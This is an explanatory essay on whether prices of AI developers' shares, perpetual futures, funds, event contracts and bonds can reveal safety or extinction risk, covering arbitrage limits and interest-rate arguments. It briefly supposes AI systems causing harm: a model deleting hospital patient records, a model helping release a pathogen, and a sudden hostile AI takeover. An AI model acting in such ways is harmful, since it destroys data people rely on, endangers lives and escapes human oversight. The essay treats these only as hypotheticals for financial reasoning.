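# Pricing the risks of AI developers: prediction markets, pooled funds and the limits to arbitrage

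## Prices, pools and arbitrage: the basic ideas

A market price is the amount at which one person sells a claim on future money and another buys it. Several kinds of claim now depend on the fortunes of AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have been listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange since 19 November 2026. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, is still private, but traders bet on its value around the clock through crypto exchanges. Other people bet on which developer will have the best model on a given date.

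The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the hope that such prices might be informative to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered knowledge better than any central planner can. Applied to AI, the idea is that some people know a lot about how dangerous a developer's models are, and that when some of them trade, they move the price. This works only if the claim pays a different amount when harm occurs and informed traders can act on what they know, and neither condition is safe to assume.

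### Three risks in one price

Commercial risk is the chance that a business earns less than its investors hoped, without anyone being harmed. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.96 billion. If demand stops growing, shareholders will lose a lot of money even if every model works as intended.

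Safety risk is the chance that a developer's model or conduct causes harm costly enough to affect the developer's value. Suppose a model with access to a hospital's computers deletes patient records. The developer pays damages, loses customers and perhaps has to withdraw the model. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells shares, that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

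Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm larger than the developer could pay for, up to human extinction. A model that helped someone make and release a pathogen could cause a pandemic costing trillions of dollars. Anthropic, by comparison, held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

One price can mix all three, and OpenAI's plan to list its shares shows how hard they are to separate afterwards. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the company was leaning towards a delay until 2027, mainly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, insisted on a trillion-dollar valuation. In September, Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) quoted a different reason from Altman, that OpenAI would not rush to list until it could "make confident safety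 decisions". By December OpenAI had also cut the valuation it sought from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because their interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A bet that OpenAI would list in 2026 loses under any of these explanations, so an onlooker could not have worked out from its falling price which one traders believed.

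### Four instruments

An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. If one trader buys "yes" for 30 cents, another has to buy "no" for 70 cents. The exchange holds the dollar until resolution, the decision under written rules on which side gets it. If buyers bid 28 cents for "yes" and sellers ask 32, people usually take the midpoint, 30 cents, as the price and read it as a 30% probability. Most trading on the big American platforms is not about AI. According to Asterisk, sport makes up roughly 90% of trading volume on Kalshi, and sport, crypto prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket. Asterisk found dozens of markets on AI, including $25 million of bets on which developers would have the top models on certain dates.

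A perpetual future is a bet on a price, with no end date. The long side gains when the price rises, the short side gains when it falls, and neither owns any part of the company. The price of an ordinary futures contract meets the price of the underlying asset on the contract's last day. A perpetual has no last day, so exchanges rely on a funding rate instead, which *Perpetual Contracts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes as a periodic payment between the two sides. When the contract trades above the reference price, longs pay shorts; when it trades below, shorts pay longs. These payments, commonly due every one to eight hours, give traders a reason to take the side that pushes the contract back towards the reference price.

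A private company has no continuously traded share to serve as that reference. Ventuals, a venue on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, ran perpetuals on OpenAI and Anthropic until mid-2026. Its reference price for OpenAI blended an outside estimate from the data provider Notice with a two-hour average of the contract's own price, according to DefiLlama's *Ventuals OpenAI Valuation Perp*, so traders' buying raised the reference price that was supposed to hold the contract down. Longs could still pay heavily when the contract traded above the reference. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* describes a weekend when the reference price valued Anthropic at about $934 billion and the contract traded at over $1,060 billion. Longs paid shorts more than 15% of their position in 48 hours, so a $10,000 long would have lost more than $1,500 even with no change in Anthropic's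 valuation. When Ventuals closed, it settled both contracts at their own 24-hour average prices, which put OpenAI at $1.34 trillion, as BeInCrypto's *Ventuals Exit Costs Hyperliquid Two High-Profile AI Markets* reports.

Traders in perpetuals do not have to put up the full value of a position. They deposit margin, a sum that the exchange holds to cover their losses. In Gibson Dunn's example, a trader who deposits $500 at twofold leverage controls a $1,000 position. If losses reduce the margin below a set minimum, the exchange automatically closes the position, generally before the trader has lost the whole $500. The broker Axi (2026) advertises leverage of up to 25 to 1 on its OpenAI and Anthropic contracts. At that ratio, a 4% move against the trader causes a loss equal to the entire deposit.

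A closed-end fund typically raises money from investors, buys assets with it and lists a fixed number of shares on an exchange. Investors who want to leave must find a buyer for their shares, because they cannot return them to the manager in exchange for part of the assets. The fund's net asset value (NAV) is the reported value of its assets minus its debts, per share. A fund with $100 million of assets, no debt and 10 million shares has a NAV of $10. If buyers on the exchange pay $15, the shares trade at a premium of 50%; at $8, they would trade at a discount of 20%. Traders set the share price, while the manager reports the NAV and has to estimate the value of any stake in a private company. Bloomberg's *AI's Hottest Private Firms Have Booming Crypto Shadow Market* (2026) lists closed-end funds among the products that firms were racing to offer small investors as a way to invest in the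 AI boom. The investment firm Fundrise runs one such fund.

A risk pool shares losses among its members, unlike a closed-end fund, which pools assets. If a hundred companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million, any one of them would need $10 million at hand to be sure of surviving. Together they expect one loss a year, so a yearly contribution of $100,000 each covers the average. The pool charges somewhat more to pay its staff and build a reserve for bad years. Each member buys protection from the others and sells protection to them, though outside investors may take over part of the losses for a fee, for instance through catastrophe bonds. The contribution is the price of protection, and it depends on an estimate of how often losses happen and how large they are. It also depends on the losses happening separately, since a single event that hit all hundred members would leave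 the pool owing $1 billion at once.

### Textbook arbitrage and what it assumes

Arbitrage, in the textbook sense, means buying a cheap claim and selling an identical dear one at the same moment:

- Today: buy claim A for $95 and sell the identical claim B for $100, which leaves $5 in hand.
- At the end: A brings in exactly what B costs, so the $5 is profit whatever happened in between.

Event contracts allow arbitrage without borrowing. If "yes" costs 40 cents on one exchange and "no" on the same question costs 55 cents on another, a trader who buys both spends 95 cents and collects a dollar either way, before fees. Arbitrage closes price gaps because buying raises the lower price and selling lowers the higher one. This is what people mean when they say that markets correct their mistakes. It requires four conditions, and claims on AI developers usually fail to meet at least one.

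Arbitrage needs a close substitute. Coin Insider's *Hyperliquid's Anthropic Futures Market Records $1.7 Billion in Trading* reports that on the morning after Anthropic's first day on Nasdaq, a perpetual on its shares traded in the low $90s, while the shares had closed at $97.17. Unlike in the two-line example above, traders could not lock in this gap, because Nasdaq was shut and the share price could have moved by the time it reopened. Holding the cheaper perpetual also cost money, since longs were still paying shorts about 5.5% a year, according to UA.News' *Crypto traders valued AI company Anthropic 5% below its first close*. The substitutes for OpenAI are even less close. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, is one of OpenAI's biggest backers, and its shares fell 13% in a day on the report of the delayed listing, but anyone who buys SoftBank to bet on OpenAI also buys a share of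 its other holdings.

An arbitrageur usually does not own the more expensive claim, so arbitrage also requires short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, buying one back later and returning it to the lender. A trader who sells a borrowed share at $97 and buys it back at $80 keeps $17, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $150 instead, the trader loses $53, and the possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling. Shares in private companies are very hard to borrow, which is part of the appeal of perpetuals, since anyone with margin can short them.

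Newly listed companies pose a milder form of the problem, because early owners usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, and that the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% face one of up to 365. Exceptions cover about 3.6 billion shares, but ordinary employees could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day. The public offering itself was 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), roughly a twelfth of those outstanding. The lock-up therefore left the people who know most about the company's models little scope to sell in the first weeks, even if they thought the price was too high.

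The third requirement is capital, because even a riskless trade ties up money until it pays out, and a short position needs margin every day. The sums behind some of these prices are tiny compared with the companies' valuations. Perpetuals on OpenAI had $27.8 million of open interest (the value of positions not yet closed) on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Held 84% of Anthropic-Linked Perpetual Open Interest* (2026), while the company was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Anthropic perpetual was larger, at about $259 million after the listing, and one trader's $30 million short made up more than a tenth of its open interest. Its operator, Trade.xyz, capped the total at $400 million, so an informed trader with a billion dollars to commit could not have placed the bet there.

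Finally, there has to be a date by which the two prices must meet. Event contracts have such a date, while shares, closed-end funds and perpetuals do not, although a stock-market listing can serve as one. The Anthropic perpetual traded near $111 just before the first Nasdaq trade, at $111.50. Anthropic had sold its shares to investors at $83 the evening before, so the contract was close to the opening price rather than the offer price. In October MNX, a crypto exchange, launched futures on OpenAI and Anthropic that expire at the end of 2027. If a company is still private by then, settlement relies on valuations from funding rounds or private share sales, and as a last resort MNX can set the price itself, according to BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026). Such a deadline forces the contract's price to match the settlement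 value, even if that value is wrong.

Where one of the four is missing, a trader may still profit from a mistaken price, but only by taking a risk. Such a trade is a corrective bet, which profits if the price returns to fundamental value. Fundamental value is what the claim is worth given its future payments and their risk, apart from what others may pay for it. Economists use the term limits to arbitrage for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from placing corrective bets, or from placing enough of them to matter.

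### Which claims trade in December 2026

Regulation limits who can trade contracts on AI developers. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, approved the first US perpetual, a bitcoin contract, in May 2026, but Gibson Dunn notes that perpetuals on company shares still need case-by-case review. The contracts on AI developers therefore trade mostly offshore. Hyperliquid and Trade.xyz are not officially open to American traders, according to Mint's *The $500 billion experiment to build 24/7 markets on blockchain*. Crypto venues open and close contracts within months, as Ventuals did, so the date of each report in the table matters.

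| Claim | Where it trades | What the buyer gets | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | Nasdaq, as ANT | Part-ownership | Anthropic, 20 November |
| Perpetual on Anthropic's share price | Trade.xyz, on Hyperliquid | A bet on the share price | Coin Insider, 20 November |
| OpenAI shares | Private sales only; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | Part-ownership | EconoTimes, 1 December |
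| Perpetuals on OpenAI's valuation | Binance, Axi and others | A bet on an estimated value | EconoTimes, 17 November |
| Futures on both valuations, to the end of 2027 | MNX, outside the US | A bet on the value at expiry | BigGo Finance, 14 October |
| SoftBank shares | Stock exchange | A share in a company with a large OpenAI stake | The Decoder, June |
| Closed-end funds with private AI stakes | Stock exchanges | A share in a mixed portfolio | Bloomberg, May |
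| Event contracts on AI developers | Kalshi, Polymarket | 1 dollar if the event occurs | Asterisk, data to March |

### Questions to ask of a price

Before reading a judgement about safety into one of these prices, a reader needs to answer the following questions in order, because a bad answer to the first can make the others irrelevant.

1. What does the claim pay if a catastrophe happens, and would anyone be there to collect?
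2. If it is an event contract, how far can its price stand from the true probability?
3. When safety news arrives, how much of the price movement is due to that news?
4. If it is a fund, how far is the share price from NAV, and how good is the NAV?
5. Could a trader who spots an error survive the error growing first?
6. Can a lender, a client or an exchange force that trader out early?
7. Will anyone ever observe the true value, so that the bet can pay?
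8. Would an insurer or an investor put a price on the risk directly, and what event would make the policy pay?

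## What each claim pays if a catastrophe happens

People who expect trouble at an AI developer have a reason to trade on that belief only if some claim pays them when the trouble comes. Listing who receives what for each size of harm shows whether any claim does. The example here is an imaginary developer with little debt and shares worth $1.5 trillion in total.

### From a lawsuit to extinction

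Suppose one of the developer's models deletes patient records in dozens of hospitals, and damages and lost customers cost the company $75 billion. Its shares should fall by about 5%. A shareholder with $10,000 in the company loses $500, and a trader who had shorted the same amount gains $500. The exchange and both parties are still there to settle the trade, so anyone who knew that the model was unreliable could have profited by selling beforehand, and such selling can make the share price reflect a safety risk of this size.

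Now suppose that a model helps someone make and release a pathogen, and that courts hold the developer liable for $10 trillion. Shareholders lose their $1.5 trillion, but because they have limited liability, nobody can make them pay the company's remaining debts. Even if the injured took over the whole company at its old value, $8.5 trillion of the harm would stay with them, their insurers and their governments. A 1% chance of this event is an expected harm of $100 billion, of which shareholders bear $15 billion, so if investors were perfectly informed, the developer's shares would fall by 1%. They would also fall by 1% if the harm were $100 trillion, because shareholders don't bear any harm beyond the value of their equity.

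Because of this cap, a share price can rise on a decision that does harm on balance. Suppose that releasing a model has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to the developer's value and a 1% chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. Ignoring benefits to customers, the average gain is $99 billion and the average loss is $100 billion, so the release loses $1 billion on average. Shareholders bear only $15 billion of that loss, so they gain $84 billion on average. If the release surprises traders, the shares should rise by almost 6%. Compulsory insurance could change this calculation by making the developer pay in advance for losses above the cap.

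In the worst case everyone dies, and the shares, bonds, cash and winnings of anyone who predicted it all become worthless. The table compares the claims, assuming a closed-end fund that keeps a tenth of its assets in the developer.

| Claim | $75 billion of damages | $10 trillion of damages | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the developer | Falls about 5% | Falls to about zero | No owner left |
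| Short position in a perpetual | Gains about 5% | Gains up to 100%, if the longs' margin covers it | Nobody to collect |
| Closed-end fund | NAV falls about 0.5% | NAV falls about 10%, more if other holdings suffer | No owner left |
| "Yes" on an event contract about the incident | 1 dollar | 1 dollar, if the exchange still works | Nobody to collect |
| Inflation-linked government bond | Pays in full | Probably pays in full | Nobody to collect |
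| Money spent beforehand | Already enjoyed | Already enjoyed | Already enjoyed |

### Why nobody can win a bet on extinction

If an event contract pays 1 dollar if AI causes human extinction by 2035, "yes" is worth nothing to a trader who wants money, whether the true probability is 0.1% or 50%. At a price of 5 cents, a buyer who puts the probability at 50% would calculate an expected payout of ten times the price. But if extinction happens, the buyer is dead and no exchange is left to pay out, and if it doesn't, the buyer loses the 5 cents. The holder of "no" wins whenever the contract is settled.

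An onlooker could not learn much from a price above zero either. Some people might buy "yes" to make a point, and holders of "no" want compensation for tying up their money until 2035, so "no" trades below a dollar. Forecasters who state a probability without betting avoid both problems, although nobody could score a correct forecast of extinction.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express the same point using the standard theory of asset prices. In that theory, the price of a claim is the average, over all possible futures, of its payoff Y times a factor M, called the stochastic discount factor. M measures how much investors today value an extra dollar in each future. It is high in a depression, when people are poor, and low in a boom. M is zero after extinction, and also in an imagined economy of unlimited plenty, where an extra dollar buys nothing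 that people lack. Within this theory, "doom" and "bliss" therefore have identical effects on prices, so prices can't be used to tell them apart.

Andrews and Farboodi also point out, in their July 2026 revision, that the risk of extinction does not change the relative prices of claims that pay on the same date. Suppose one claim pays $100 in ten years and another pays $60 on the same day, both only if humanity survives. If investors come to believe in a 10% chance of extinction before then, both claims lose a tenth of their value and the ratio between them stays the same. So comparing the price of an AI developer's future earnings with the price of a supermarket's earnings in the same year cannot reveal the chance of extinction. Whole companies are a little different, because a company whose profits lie further in the future has more to lose from early extinction.

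### One share price, two unknowns

A simple valuation formula shows how the danger of total loss enters a share price. Let C be the cash that the developer can pay its owners per year now, g the rate at which that cash grows, r the yearly return that investors demand, and h the hazard rate, the probability per year of losing everything, given that it has not happened yet. For cash that arrives t years from now:

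- if the developer survives, the cash has grown to C × e^(gt);
- the chance that it survives that long is e^(−ht);
- waiting reduces the value of each dollar by the factor e^(−rt).

Multiplying the three gives C × e^(−(r + h − g)t). Adding this up over all future years gives the value of the company:

V = C / (r + h − g), as long as r + h is larger than g.

With C = 4, r = 10% and g = 6%, V is 4 / 0.04 = 100. A hazard of 1% per year, which gives the developer only a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, lowers V to 4 / 0.05 = 80. Without the hazard, a slowdown in growth from 6% to 5% also lowers V to 80. Someone who sees the price drop from 100 to 80 therefore cannot tell whether investors expect a catastrophe or somewhat weaker sales.

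Higher growth and a higher hazard can also cancel out. If a new model raises growth to 7% and the hazard to 1%, V stays at 100. A developer could trade at a constant price for years while its products become both more useful and more dangerous.

An independent estimate of growth would not solve the problem, because h covers everything that could wipe out the shareholders. A rival could take all the customers, lenders could seize the company after a failed expansion, or a government could nationalise it. A claim that none of these events would affect is better for estimating the hazard of extinction.

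### The interest-rate argument

Government bonds are such a claim. At the start of 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that the danger of extinction, if investors believed in it, would show up in real interest rates (rates after inflation). Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory and the evidence. The argument concerns transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

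A loan comes closer than an event contract to being a workable bet on extinction, because the person betting on extinction gets the money first. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At a real interest rate of zero, you can borrow $10 now and repay $5 on average. You gain from borrowing until the rate reaches 100%, when you would repay $20 if you survive, or $10 on average. If many people thought this way, they would save less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up.

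The textbook version is the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues count the risk of death as part of impatience; with the two written separately, the rule is

real interest rate = ρ + h + σ × g.

Here ρ is pure impatience, h is the yearly hazard of extinction and g is now the growth of consumption in the whole economy. The curvature of utility, σ, describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At σ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With ρ = 1%, σ = 1, growth of 2% and no hazard, the real rate is 3%. An extinction hazard of 2% per year raises it to 5%. With no hazard, growth of 30% per year, which some researchers think AI could bring about, would raise the rate to 31%, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich soon.

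Chow and colleagues then fed forecasts of AI into a version of this model with uncertainty. They took the annual chance of transformative AI from the researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that transformative AI, if it arrived, would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. The model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points.

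The actual yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to come soon or investors were badly wrong. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. A somewhat higher yield since 2022 would not settle the matter. The 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points during 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI.

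In a variation on their main result, Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, and the 30-year interest rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. On this theory, interest rates depend on how soon AI transforms the world and hardly at all on whether anyone survives it.

### How good is the evidence?

Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues plotted the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia against later economic growth, and high yields tended to come before high growth. They warned that the data points overlap in time and that the four economies move together, so the chart has fewer independent observations than points. The 2023 paper adds real rates for 89 countries, calculated from professional forecasts of inflation. Several other economists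 have found a weak or negative relationship, though Andrews and Farboodi note that those studies used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost no direct evidence for extinction, and rely on studies of people who learn something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives, and people in the areas that received it saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

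These studies partly answer the common objection that people who fear doom do not go on a spending spree. Saving means giving up the pleasure of spending now, whether or not humanity survives. A cautious person might overlook this and plan only for the worlds in which humanity survives, because savings are useless after extinction. Still, a person who expects to die while others live on is in a different position from someone who expects everyone to die together, and nobody has measured how fear of everyone dying affects saving.

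Fear of a smaller catastrophe lowers interest rates, whereas fear of extinction raises them. If investors expect a pandemic that ruins the economy but leaves most people alive, they will want savings for the bad years, and their demand for safe bonds will push down the yield. A low real yield could therefore mean that investors fear neither kind of catastrophe, or that they fear both and the two effects cancel out.

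### Who would correct the interest rate?

A price reflects only what traders with enough money have considered. In the comments under the essay by Chow and colleagues, one reader argued that almost no traders have a probability of transformative AI in mind, and that the few who do control too little capital to move prices. Others doubted this, given the publicity around AI and the money at stake. Chow and colleagues had put the possible gain from betting against US government bonds at roughly $1 trillion. But a reader familiar with the trading firm Jane Street replied that it does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and find someone to provide hundreds of millions of dollars.

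The commenters also argued about Covid-19 as a test case. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. One commenter thought this was late, because two weeks earlier their household had been discussing what to stock up on. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day when at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. If people still disagree about when investors should have reacted to a virus, they will find it harder to agree on the right price for extinction by AI, which has no precedent.

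A trader who correctly predicts a catastrophe benefits only if paid in time to use the money. Chow and colleagues suggested selling long-term government bonds short. If real rates rise by 3 percentage points, a fund of bonds with a duration of 20 years (meaning that its price falls by roughly 20% for each point) loses about 60%, and the short seller gains that much. The trade works only if other investors come to share the short seller's view while the economy still functions. If a hostile AI took over without warning, the bond price would never move. Chow and colleagues replied that this objection requires believing both in a very sudden takeover and in very inattentive markets. The profit could still come late, however. A commenter observed that a trader who waits ten years for the correction might end up rich with three years of normal life left.

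Chow and colleagues also replied that someone who borrows and spends today gains whether or not the market ever corrects itself. This is true, but the borrowing of a few thousand worried people would not visibly change the yield on US government debt. Lenders limit how much a household can borrow, and private investors held about $17 trillion of that debt when Chow and colleagues wrote. I would therefore be cautious about treating low rates as an estimate of extinction risk, even if they are good evidence that most wealthy investors do not plan around it.

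Faster growth also might not raise interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer and so want to save more. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that the wealthy have the most influence on prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly leave most people out. Maresca's result weakens the inference from low rates to slow growth, but it does not affect the argument about extinction, which would kill both groups.

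### Bond yields around model releases

Another way to test the theory is to see how bond yields change around AI news. In the 2025 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi took 15 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024, and compared US government bond yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

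Yields fell by a median of more than 0.1 percentage points for most maturities. Random dates produced a result this extreme only about 4% of the time for 30-year bonds, but 15% of the time for 10-year bonds, which is too often to rule out chance. The movements were no larger than usual, but they were downward more consistently than chance would suggest.

The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and excludes DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where it moved closer. For those releases, after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance was 0.7% for the 15-day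 window and 4% for a 30-day window. For all 30 releases together, the probabilities were 3.9% and 13.2%, so the overall effect is much less certain.

The simple interest-rate argument predicts the opposite. If faster AI means either rapid growth or a greater danger of extinction, yields should rise on such news. Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per year, or lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of almost 3%. That should have added about 3 points to real yields in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year yield that ended the year at 1.6% in total.

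Another piece of evidence against extinction as the whole explanation is that ordinary government bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity, at least for long maturities. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability cannot change the ratio of their prices. Investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

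Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternative explanations. Maresca's mechanism would fit, and so would a rise in the wealth of rich households, which save more of what they gain and put part of it into bonds. Good news about AI might also make the US government seem more likely to repay its debts, although the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download, so the result depends on which releases are studied. Andrews and Farboodi's study is decent evidence that bond investors respond to AI, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

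### Why frightened investors might buy AI shares

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who pay high prices for AI shares out of fear rather than optimism. They fear that AI will take over people's work and that most of the gains will go to the owners of private AI companies. Ordinary investors cannot buy stakes in those companies, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance.

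In the model, a sudden leap in AI, the "singularity" of the title, happens with a small probability each year. When it does, the economy grows by 50%, but the typical household's share of consumption halves, so it has 25% less to spend. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Since the economy has also grown, AI dividends more than triple, while other dividends rise by only 20%. AI stocks therefore pay most when the household is poorest. With the risk aversion the model assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before.

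Raising the yearly probability of the leap from 0.1% to 1% raises the price of AI shares from 10.4 to 26.5 times their yearly dividends, and the price of other shares from 9.8 to 13.3 times. AI shares more than double in price even though the household is ten times more likely to suffer a painful loss.

The risk of extinction weakens the effect, because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to claim it. If a fifth of these leaps kill everyone, the ratio for AI shares drops from 26.5 to 20.5 and the ratio for other shares from 13.3 to 12.0. A developer's share price might therefore rise because investors are more afraid of losing their livelihoods, or fall because they are more afraid of dying.

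The model shows that this is possible but does not establish that it explains actual prices. Its comparison with real markets is loose. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but growing profits could also explain this. AI agents wrote the whole paper except for a preface and most of an appendix. In the preface, Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, admits that one proposition, about households that would block the development of AI, is wrong as written. The share prices above do not depend on that proposition.

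The model's premium would largely disappear if ordinary investors could buy every stake in private AI companies. If a large private developer lists its shares, then on this theory ordinary investors' demand for other AI shares as insurance should fall. Some of that demand would remain, because investors still could not buy shares in developers that do not yet exist.

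## Reading a probability from a prediction market on an AI developer

An event contract avoids some of the problems with shares and bonds, because its payout depends on one stated event and its price already looks like a probability. Before estimating a probability range from that price, a careful reader checks the resolution rules, the trading volume, the bid-ask spread and who may trade, and allows for fees and locked-up money.

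### What people bet on

Much of the money is bet on which developer has the best model. Polymarket's contract for the end of June 2026 had attracted about $16 million by that month, according to Blockchain News' *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%*. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) puts Kalshi's contract for the end of the year at $8.7 million by mid-August. Kalshi settles that contract using LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A model could top that ranking even if it were more dangerous than the one it displaced.

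Bets on release dates and stock-market listings are popular too. Drew reports nearly $10 million of bets on one OpenAI model in *When Will We Reach AGI*. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* counted more than a dozen Polymarket contracts on Anthropic's listing, and Kalshi's customers could bet on which bank would lead it.

Contracts more closely related to safety attract far less money. Struct's *Openai Markets*, a list of Polymarket contracts on 27 April 2026, includes one on OpenAI announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one on an American AI safety law, each with only a few thousand dollars of recent trading. None of the first 24 contracts on that list pays out if a model causes deaths or large damage, and no real-money contract on a serious safety incident appears to exist. The nearest substitute may be a contract on whether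 the US government will remove public access to another Anthropic model. That contract had a volume of $10,400 in July, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

Prediction markets have listed contracts on a training pause. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces one from Kalshi, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) describes another. Neither gives the trading volume, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the price reflects a thousand dollars of trading or a million.

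| Contract | Platform | Price | Total volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is the best AI at the end of 2026 | Kalshi | 66%, 14 August | $8.72 million, all developers | Lance! |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 16%, 27 April | Not given | Struct |
| US enacts AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 27%, 27 April | Not given | Struct |
| Government removes access to another Anthropic model | Polymarket | 31%, July | $10,400 | Orrery |
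| One of four developers pauses before 2027 | Kalshi | 13%, June | Not given | Solflare |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October | Polymarket | 40%, 10 October | Not given | 24/7 Wall St. |

### Contracts that exchanges withdraw or may not list

Polymarket once offered a contract on when a nuclear weapon would next detonate. It attracted close to a million dollars within hours, and Polymarket then removed it and deleted the public record, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. This was unusual, because many older contracts remain visible after paying out. In October 2026, after a public outcry, Polymarket also withdrew a contract on whether prosecutors would charge seven men in a sexual assault case. People had bet more than $450,000 on it.

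In the United States, the CFTC also bans trading related to "activity that is unlawful under Federal or State law", according to CBS News' *Polymarket removes bets on outcome of Cornell sexual assault case*. This ban would presumably cover a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, but it should not cover contracts on milder safety events, such as a training pause or a model recall.

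The rules may change soon, as the CFTC proposed new ones in 2026. According to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026), the federal regulators who once tried to stop election betting now support it. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that several states, including New York and Utah, have sued Kalshi and Polymarket for running illegal gambling operations. The companies reply that event contracts are financial derivatives, which only the CFTC may regulate.

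### Read the rules before the price

Kalshi's pause contract pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027, with the New York Times as the source. The word "any" makes this much easier to satisfy than the headline suggests. Read literally, it covers OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). That pause would not have met the terms of Metaculus' *labs pausing large training runs*, a question without money that asked about a pause of *all* training runs above a certain size before 2026. Forecasters there gave 5%. Comparing that with Kalshi's 13% would show little about whether anyone had become more worried, because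 the definitions and the dates both differ.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while smaller research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether delaying a training run that has not begun counts as a pause, and a trader needs to settle that before buying. The deadline also matters, because someone who bought "yes" on a pause by the end of October could foresee this decision correctly and still lose.

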